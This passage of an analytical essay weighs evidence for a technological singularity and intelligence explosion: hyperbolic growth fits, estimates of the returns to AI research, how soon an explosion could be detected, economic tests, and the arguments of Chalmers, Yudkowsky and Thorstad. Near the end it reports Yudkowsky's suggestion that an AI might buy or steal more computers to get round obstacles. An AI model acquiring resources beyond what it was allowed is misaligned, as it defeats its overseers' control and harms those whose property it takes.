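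The calculations by Bellina and colleagues show how unstable this makes the result. Their fit gives 2058 ± 18 years for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. They explain that the answer depends heavily on the last event in each series. It also depends on using the right reference year. They count the ages on the Modis–Kurzweil list back from 2020, which would put the invention of the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1970 and the rise of the internet in 2015. The ages make sense only if counted back from about 2000, and the same fit then gives 2038.

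Korotayev's curve predicts that each gap between milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list will take up about half of the time left before 2029. Starting from 1995, the next milestones should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the invention of agriculture. A believer could propose smartphones, language models and the AI proofs of 2026, but a sceptic could reply that these are all parts of one computer revolution. The list has no rule for deciding between them, so it can't count against the theory whatever happens.

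### Why the dates agree

Many different methods give surprisingly similar dates for when growth would become infinite. Most fall in this century, including the one in Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, which extrapolates the growth of innovation.

| Fit | What grows | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 2026 |
| Yakovenko | Population since 1700 | 2030 |
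| *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* | Population | 2037 |
| Heylighen | Innovation | About 2040 |
| Roodman | World output | Wide range, centred on the 2040s |
| Bellina and colleagues | World output since 700 | 2048 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population and output | About 2052 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population since 1000 | 2084 |

This agreement on a singularity in this century is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it follows from recent growth rates. On a hyperbola, the number of years left before a quantity becomes infinite equals one divided by its current growth rate. Growth of 1% a year puts that date a hundred years away, and growth of 2% puts it fifty years away. World population and output have mostly grown at between 1% and 5% a year since 1950. A hyperbola fitted to almost any such series should therefore reach infinity within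 about a century, whether or not the growth is really hyperbolic.

The rule can also reveal a bad fit. Bellina and colleagues' output curve is a squared hyperbola that becomes infinite about 28 years after 2018. The growth rate of such a curve is two divided by the years left, which implies growth of about 7% in 2018, but they give the actual rate as about 3%. The curve matches the size of the economy but not its growth rate, and the date of infinity depends on that rate.

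### A slowdown or a transition

Even if a hyperbola did fit some quantity well until today, its singularity would be open to interpretation. Bellina and colleagues distinguish two interpretations. Some people, including Korotayev and Modis, see the singularity as a warning that growth must soon slow down. Others, including Kurzweil and several writers on *Big History* (the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards), see it as a sign of a coming transition. Heylighen similarly expects the internet to develop into a "global brain" at about the date his curve gives.

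Bellina and colleagues think the curve supports neither conclusion. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, so every invention increases the number of possible inventions. The model's singularity disappears if new things appear in separate steps, as real inventions and births do. The model also contains nothing that could cause a slowdown, such as a shortage of resources, so it can't predict when one will happen. Using separate steps, they forecast milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the date when the smooth version of the model becomes infinite.

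Population is the one case whose outcome we know. Its growth slowed, as the first reading predicts, but more than fifty years before the date of infinity and for a reason the formula did not include. There was no worsening shortage of food or space as 2026 approached. The change in family size was also a real transition in how people live, and *Models of the World human population growth* considers whether to treat it as a phase transition, like water turning to ice. So both readings were partly right, but neither would have helped someone in 1960 foresee what happened.

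### The next curve

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to Hanson's 1998 symposium, thought that these episodes followed a pattern. People first watched the population explosion, which followed the hyperbola for a time. When it slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed, they turned to expansion into space. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. Chislenko argued that people naturally focus on whatever is about to peak, because it is the strongest trend at the time. All of history then looks like preparation for that one explosion, and everyone forgets the previous one. He compared such projections to calculating when his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy kept doubling in height every five years.

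This explains well why singularities always seem near, but it does not show that the current favourite will peak. Chislenko's own example is awkward for him, because he suggested that people might soon lose interest in the speed of computers, and computers have improved enormously since 1998.

Defenders answer more directly that growth in technology may continue where growth in population stopped. Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has returned "as a hypothesis about software". In Kremer's account, growth accelerates because more people produce more ideas, and more ideas support more people. Falling birth rates broke the second link. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy could restore the loop by building more of them instead of raising more children.

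The history of technology gives this answer only limited support. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, with no sign of a singularity, while the number of distinct technological categories grew roughly linearly until 1980. Patents are a crude measure, since patent law changes and patents vary enormously in value. But patent growth did not become hyperbolic even though the number of researchers rose enormously over this period and they began using computers.

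A defender can reply that people were doing nearly all the thinking throughout that period, so the loop had not closed. That is reasonable, but it means the historical curve is no longer evidence for the date. The growth Kremer described depended on births and food, while growth driven by AI would depend on chips, electricity and how quickly research gets harder. Both could follow the same equation with completely different numbers, and the new numbers could only come from data on AI research.

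## Does AI progress show growth of the required kind?

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give figures from the AI company Anthropic. AI wrote a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, according to Li and colleagues, AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for each day a person worked.

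CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a think tank at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see this as the start of the feedback loop that Good predicted, while others see better tools, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. The figures fit both views because they measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster research goes. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%.

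To choose between the two views, we need to know whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Researchers usually reduce this question to a single number, the returns to research (r).

### What r measures

Chan and colleagues start from Charles Jones's model of research, in which λ stands for how much extra labour helps and β for how quickly new ideas get harder to find:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β).

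Here A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The returns to research are the ratio r = λ/β.

If companies expand their human research staff at a steady percentage rate, software quality also settles into exponential growth, doubling r times for every doubling of research effort. With r at 1.39, twice the effort makes the software 2.6 times as good (2^1.39 ≈ 2.6). This doesn't start a feedback loop while people do the research, because better software doesn't create more people. But once AI systems do all the research, software that is 2.6 times as good also supplies 2.6 times as much research labour. That is more than the doubling of effort that produced the improvement, so progress speeds up. With r at 0.7, twice the effort would make the software only 1.6 times as good,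 and progress would slow down.

The equation therefore predicts exponential progress before automation whether r is above or below 1, so researchers can't find r from the shape of today's curves. They have to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown.

### The estimates so far

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI software has in recent years become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff, so r, the ratio of the two, is 1.07.

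Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ege Erdil and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
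| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. All the estimates are also weakened by the difficulty of counting research effort. For example, a language model may benefit from an idea that somebody developed for recognising images, but a count of language researchers would leave that person out.

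Software progress is even harder to measure. Tadepalli averages four measurements, three of which fall between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. For the fourth, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old types of model with and without particular inventions. They found that inventions that help equally at every scale had improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. Most of the remaining gains came from inventions that help more as training runs get larger. The fourth measurement alone would give an r of about 0.1. An explosion driven purely by software would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, so it could not rely on ever larger training runs to increase the gains from its inventions.

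### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues' central values, which Li and colleagues quote, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time since full automation |
|---|---|---|
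| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14.1 months |
| Ninth | 16 days | 17.3 months |
| All the rest | 1.7 months together | 19.0 months |

After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

Li and colleagues use the same values but reach infinity sooner, at 16.65 months. The difference comes from what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. In their smooth model, it describes the growth rate at the first instant. Growth then speeds up, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. "About 17 months" is therefore the time to infinity in their calculation and the time to a tenfold speed-up in the other, though neither group believes growth will actually become infinite.

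The λ of 1.40 is hard to accept, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones kept λ at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. The difference does not matter very much, because if λ were exactly 1 and r stayed the same, the smooth model would reach infinity after about 23 months.

A lower r would matter far more. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a probability distribution for r in which most values lie between about 0.73 and 2.09, and r has a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the smooth model has an even chance of reaching infinity within about 17 months, but a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. The average wait is infinite because r might be only slightly above 1, and the wait grows without limit as r approaches 1. These percentages depend on the distribution they chose, so they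 are not a forecast.

Other kinds of research can help software drive the feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several kinds of research that help one another, in an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. In this model, a field whose own returns are too low for explosive growth can still take part in it, because progress in other fields helps its research.

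### More workers or better workers

The calculations based on a single r treat research labour as one quantity that companies can add up. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost at once, but progress is still limited by how fast people finish theirs. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, so the AI workforce never grows.

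Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two decides whether growth explodes. For efficiency, the value is the 1.07 given earlier. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and on how long skilled people took to do the same tasks. Tadepalli uses these times to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On this estimate, each time the length of task that AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a value of 3.45, well above 1. But the estimate of how much work consists of long tasks is based on only 15 tasks of more than four hours.

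Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both numbers were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what researchers should measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

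Tadepalli defines an explosion differently from Chan and colleagues, so their results are not directly comparable. In Tadepalli's model, growth must keep accelerating until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen within months. If research sped up tenfold and then levelled off, only Chan and colleagues would count it as an explosion.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

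AI research needs computers to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of the input to AI research. If this is right and the amount of computing stays fixed, doubling the research labour raises the total input by only 26%. They find that this cuts the returns to labour to about a third, which puts them below 1, and in that case software alone would not cause an explosion.

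This calculation assumes that labour can partly substitute for computing power, but nobody knows how far. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is above 1, a company can do without most of one input if it has enough of the other. When it is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power, just as extra drivers are useless without extra buses. Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, but about zero when they counted only experiments on the scale of the leading models. An explosion is possible under the first estimate but not under the second.

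The dispute depends on how large experiments need to be. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many full-size experiments a month, however many AI researchers it has. Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that most experiments can be much smaller. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that more research might improve these predictions. Forethought adds that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs. But a small experiment may reveal little about what works in a large model, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that could help settle the dispute, such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets.

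Training data might also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research offers similar feedback, because an agent can change a program and see whether it runs better. In biology, an agent may have to wait for cells to grow. An explosion might therefore make machines far better at programming than at medicine.

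Tasks that AI still can't do are a different kind of obstacle, because they become more important as AI speeds up everything else. If people still have to do 5% of the work at their normal speed, research can be at most 20 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that such tasks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes them over quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks AI will take over last.

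Factories and power stations would limit an intelligence explosion that depends on better hardware, but not directly one that needs no new chips. They would also limit most of the economic effects of either kind. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulation all take time.

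### What a delay does to the infinity

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and an idea that requires a new model can't help with research until that training is finished. Li and colleagues add such a delay to the equation. The difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software, but the research labour depends on the software of D months ago.

They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents the software from becoming infinite at a finite date. This is because the AI workforce can make only finite progress during each delay, much as in Ord's rounds of fixed length.

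Even with a delay of three months, an r of 1.39 means that the *logarithm* of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved about a millionfold six months later, and about a trillionfold six months after that. This is double exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil prefers.

The theorem applies only if every improvement is delayed. Li and colleagues say that it does not cover a system with a second, immediate source of feedback. Companies have faster ways to improve AI, such as training an existing model further or making it cheaper to run. But these may stop producing much improvement before the next large training run is finished.

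The infinity can also disappear if companies move a growing share of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. With Chan and colleagues' central values, growth becomes an ordinary exponential if that share reaches 47% when the software is ten times as good as at the start, and 85% when it is a thousand times as good. Moving a constant share only postpones the infinity.

### How soon anyone could tell

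Li and colleagues calculate how soon an explosion could be detected after it starts, under ideal conditions. Their observer sees every improvement the moment it happens and knows how fast improvements came at the start. The observer has to decide whether improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, which gives steady exponential growth, or whether each one makes the next arrive sooner by a known factor.

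The choice is difficult because the waiting times are random. Three quick improvements in a row might mean that research is accelerating, or they might be luck. The next table again uses Chan and colleagues' central values, and shows how many improvements the observer must see to keep the chance of either mistake at 5% or less.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until then | Average time left before infinity |
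|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

An observer gets the most warning when improvements are small and frequent. If progress comes in doublings, the observer can't be confident until research is already more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

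Real observers would do worse because they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues think this alone would raise the number of improvements needed by a little over half, though they have not proved it. It is also unclear what counts as one improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, then withdrew three because of a sign error, but it would be wrong to count the remaining 719 as equally important discoveries.

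Unlike the ideal observer, people inside the companies would know why research was speeding up. If AI agents were clearly finding most of the new ideas, the staff would have evidence of a loop before the dates of the improvements were enough to show one.

### What the curves show so far

Tadepalli reports that, on METR's measure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Task length grows 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and 6.9-fold at the second.

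The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and has risen by roughly 15 a year since. Growth was linear in both periods, with a steeper slope in the second, but the scale works somewhat like Elo ratings in chess, so linear growth on it could be exponential on another scale.

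| Measure | Recent trend | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task AI can complete | 6.9-fold a year since 2023 | Exponential, faster than before |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 15 points a year since 2024 | Linear, steeper than before |
| Computing power used to train leading models | About 4.5-fold a year | Exponential |
| Efficiency of AI software | About 2.5-fold a year, but disputed | Usually assumed to be exponential |
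| Research staff at leading AI companies | About 2.4-fold a year since late 2022 | Exponential |
| American output per hour of work | Mostly 1% to 3% a year since the 1940s | Slow exponential |

The first two rows show a jump in growth rate, or in slope, in 2023 or 2024. This is a modest discontinuity, but the early part of a hyperbola would also show such an increase. Two rates are not enough to tell whether growth is speeding up continuously or changed once from one exponential to a faster one.

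The timing suggests that AI systems doing AI research did not cause the jump. In January 2025, when both measures had already begun to rise faster, AI was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. A likelier cause is that companies spent more and found new ways to train models, such as rewarding them for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems.

AI progress also depends on growth in computing power and staff. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in METR's measure to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. If that computing power stopped growing, the measure would at first grow at less than half its present rate. A software explosion would have to make up for this loss before it could exceed today's pace.

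However, most of this evidence is too old to show a loop that began in 2026. Tadepalli's figure for METR's measure comes from a January 2026 release, and the main estimate of software efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic came later. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

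METR's measure also becomes less reliable as AI improves, because long tasks are expensive to test on people. In the version Tadepalli uses, only five of the 31 tasks that should take at least eight hours have measured human times, and the other 26 have estimates. If the curve seems to turn upwards at these lengths, it may be hard to know whether the machines improved or the estimates were wrong.

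### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he asked what would have to happen before computers could raise economic growth without limit.

He considered two routes. On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these became cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy would then become the largest part and raise overall growth. If people instead spent the savings on housing and haircuts, growth would increasingly depend on industries that improve slowly.

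On the supply side, computers and software would have to replace workers so well that companies could keep expanding production just by adding machines. This again depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between machines and workers, and it should show up in the data in several ways. Most of his tests were negative. Two supply-side trends did point towards a singularity, but they were so gradual that it would take about a century to arrive.

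The table updates the main supply-side tests in broad terms.

| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | The picture in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Still within its usual range of 1% to 3% a year |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes, slowly | Workers' share has drifted down since about 2000 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | No | AI investment is enormous, but no lasting acceleration is clear yet |
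| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes, slowly | Spending on AI data centres pushes in this direction |

Chan and colleagues write that AI companies are spending more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But a boom in building data centres raises output just as a railway boom does, whether or not the data centres later make workers more productive. The fall in workers' share of income is also ambiguous evidence, because economists have other explanations for it, including the growing power of large companies.

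The productivity test is the most direct of the four, and it shows no break in the level or growth rate of productivity. This is good evidence that an economic singularity has not started. It is much weaker evidence about machine intelligence, because productivity figures change only after companies have put a technology to use. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged the machines and often the buildings to suit the motors. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI research speeds up tenfold within a year and a half of full automation, and the government would publish only about six quarterly productivity figures in that time.

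## Does defining it as an intelligence explosion solve the problems?

Estimates of r describe a process inside AI research. They would mean the same thing even if everyone could foresee the results and understand every machine involved. Many authors therefore stopped talking about horizons and kept only Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones.

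### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010) gave the most careful defence of this version in *The Singularity*. He found the word used loosely, for ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly, for speed and intelligence going to infinity. He placed the core sense between these. It requires Good's loop, but neither speed nor intelligence has to become infinite, and machines can become more intelligent without becoming faster.

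His argument uses three levels of machine intelligence. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human, and *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades after that.
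4. So there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

Each line holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Without that restriction, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

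He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise relies on *extendible* methods, which people can easily improve, as almost every computer program can be. Sexual reproduction creates human-level minds but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

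The third premise restates Good's reasoning as a series of steps. Chalmers argues that if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by an amount δ, it could design a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and that the successor could do the same. Enough steps of this size would reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

But improvements of equal size at equal intervals produce steady growth rather than an explosion. If each machine takes a year to build and scores 10 points more than the last, and superintelligence is 1,000 points above the human level, reaching it takes a century of progress at a constant rate. Chalmers gets rapid growth by separately assuming that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

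In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) responded to 26 commentaries and defined a singularity as a "rapid" rise to superintelligence. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Some sceptics thought that machines would lack understanding, a body or a culture, and he answered that engineers could supply these too. Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because people were becoming more intelligent anyway. Average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect). Chalmers replied that this would add only 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best.

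Defining the singularity as an intelligence explosion avoids two faults of the other definitions, inconsistency and emptiness. An explosion would still count if people foresaw every step of it or if intelligence stopped rising at some finite level. But the definition is vague until someone supplies a scale of intelligence and says how fast the rise has to be. Because it is based on a mechanism, it also needs some reason to think that the mechanism could work.

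### A quantity without a unit

Machine tools went through something like Good's loop long ago. *Machine learning futures 6* (2016) describes how people built tools that made more precise tools, until lathes and milling machines worked far more precisely than any human hand. This improvement is uncontroversial because engineers measure precision by the tolerance of the finished part. The essay argues that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has no comparable definition of intelligence, and so switches between different aspects of it.

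Chalmers faced the same complaint. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote in an essay for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ during a talk. The 2010 article does define them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and it assumes that the comparison is based on some measure of intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that people's own point of view would distort any measure they devised. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so a huge rise in it would still matter.

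That is a good answer to Dennett, but it doesn't give us a unit for measuring intelligence. According to Ord, researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every system from least to most intelligent, they would not know what numbers to assign. Some count the kinds of task a system can do, while others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, look at how efficiently it learns new ones.

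Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 120 and 130, each 10 points better than the last, as the argument requires. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.11, so the steps shrink. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that agree with people's ordinary sense of intelligence, but that sense is unclear for anything far above the human level.

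His better solution is to leave intelligence out. He needs only two abilities, G and H. Systems that are better at G can build systems that are proportionately better at it. H is an ability people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If people can build a system 10% better than themselves at G, and each system can build one 10% better than itself, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If H becomes superhuman only after G has grown a thousandfold, that takes 73 generations.

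This makes the definition much clearer, but it also means there could be one explosion or several. An explosion in programming ability need not produce one in diplomacy or wisdom. Chalmers thinks happiness is unlikely to correlate with design skill, although systems that are better at design might be better at creating happy systems. Anyone claiming an intelligence explosion should therefore specify the ability involved.

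Speed causes a similar difficulty. In 2010 Chalmers stipulated that running faster does not make a system more intelligent. Two years later, he wrote that a being able to do the work of the Manhattan Project in one second would be very close to AI++, even if it thought no better than a gifted human. He let people stipulate which improvements count as intelligence, but two people who stipulate differently could disagree about whether the same fast machine showed that an explosion had happened.

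### Do improvements pay for further improvements?

Chalmers's key assumption, which he calls the *proportionality thesis*, is that a given increase in intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. As evidence, he offered only one comparison. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

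A parody of Good's argument shows how much depends on this assumption. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences said that what goes for designing machines may also go for teaching people. Chalmers then imagined a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including the teaching of teachers. By Good's reasoning, a teaching explosion should follow. Few people would expect one, presumably because pupils' brains set a limit that better teaching can't remove. The parody doesn't refute Good, because an AI system can change its own design, but it does show that his reasoning is incomplete without some evidence about returns.

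*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centres on these returns, asking what happens when a system reinvests its thinking in better thinking. It illustrates the possible answers with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While k was below 1, each time the team pulled out a control rod, the radiation rose a little and then levelled off. Once k reached 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes, 14 times in all, before Fermi shut the reaction down.

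The pile had a sharp threshold at k = 1, but the reaction above it grew slowly enough for people to manage because a few of the neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky calculates that if the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. A loop can therefore sustain itself without being fast, so a definition of "explosion" needs to specify whether it requires speed or only self-sustaining growth.

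Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

| Outcome | Return on reinvested thinking | Argument for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | k below 1 | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain | Life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | k slightly above 1 | The world economy has always reinvested its discoveries, and has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles in a year or less |
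| Explosion | k well above 1 | People could never reinvest their discoveries in better brains, but an AI could | One system may leave people far behind before they can react |

The process would fizzle if a million units of thinking improved a system by only the base-10 logarithm of a million, which is 6. Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the logarithm only to 6.000003, so improvement would nearly stop after the first round.

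Yudkowsky argues against this using human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. This argument is suggestive, but he admits it is greatly oversimplified, and engineers may find different things hard than natural selection did. He also says nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can calculate k in advance.

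### Five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he attacks the growth assumptions. In the version of the hypothesis he criticises, machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human average and machines control humanity's fate. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

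Thorstad first argues that growth like this would be so unusual that its defenders need very strong evidence, and that showing physics allows it isn't enough. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's model. It has less force against Chalmers, who allowed centuries for his conclusion, so how extraordinary the claim is depends partly on the definition.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Hanson had made this objection in 1998 about an imaginary engineer who keeps making itself 1% smarter. The engineer's intelligence explodes only if each improvement is no harder than the last, but real designers make the easy improvements first. He noted that computers had been making chip engineers "smarter" for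 decades without speeding up Moore's law.

Thorstad's main example is also chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. But it partly supports his opponents. That rise is a little more than four doublings of effort, and the number of components on a chip, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same figure for computing power per dollar. The figure would be lower if we counted only the thinking and left out equipment, but ideas can clearly get much harder to find while the returns stay high enough for a loop to speed up.

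This reply doesn't address Hanson's other argument. He said that making minds faster or smarter once makes some kinds of work cheaper once, so world output would jump to a higher level and then grow at its old rate. An explosion would require each jump to cause the next, and he saw little support for that in the economics he knew.

Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If even one essential step resists improvement, it limits how fast the whole process can go. Max More applied this idea to the whole world in 1998. He thought that a superintelligence would still have to raise money, wait for experiments and get slower people and companies to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to rise. A few superintelligences would therefore make little difference at first, and even millions of very fast human-level minds would bring swift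 improvement rather than a break. Gregory Benford, another of the commentators on Vinge, said that a "simple resistive term" in the equations removes any singularity, and that reality always contains such a term.

Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for a way round an obstacle. An AI might buy or steal more computers instead of waiting for a new chip factory, whereas a pile of uranium does not push the control rod back out. The difference is real, although some obstacles have no way round. More's argument is also mainly about how fast the world changes. Machines in a data centre could become far more capable while people outside noticed little, and whether that counts as a Singularity again depends on the definition.

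Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Nobody disputes that growth must eventually stop, so the strength of this objection depends on how far away the limit is. Forethought estimates, with great uncertainty, that better software could multiply the work AI gets from its hardware by about a trillion, and that better chips could multiply it by a further million.

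Forethought estimates that a trillionfold gain would be worth only about four jumps of the size that separated GPT-3 from GPT-2, or GPT-4 from GPT-3. This relates to Thorstad's last reason, that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing behind it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponentially more computing brought only linear gains.

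Ord points out that a steady rise in chess rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This weakens the evidence from games, but it doesn't give Thorstad's opponents any evidence, because neither side can say which scale measures intelligence. Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents for a scale on which intelligence has been growing exponentially and on which a thousandfold rise would bring the powers they expect.

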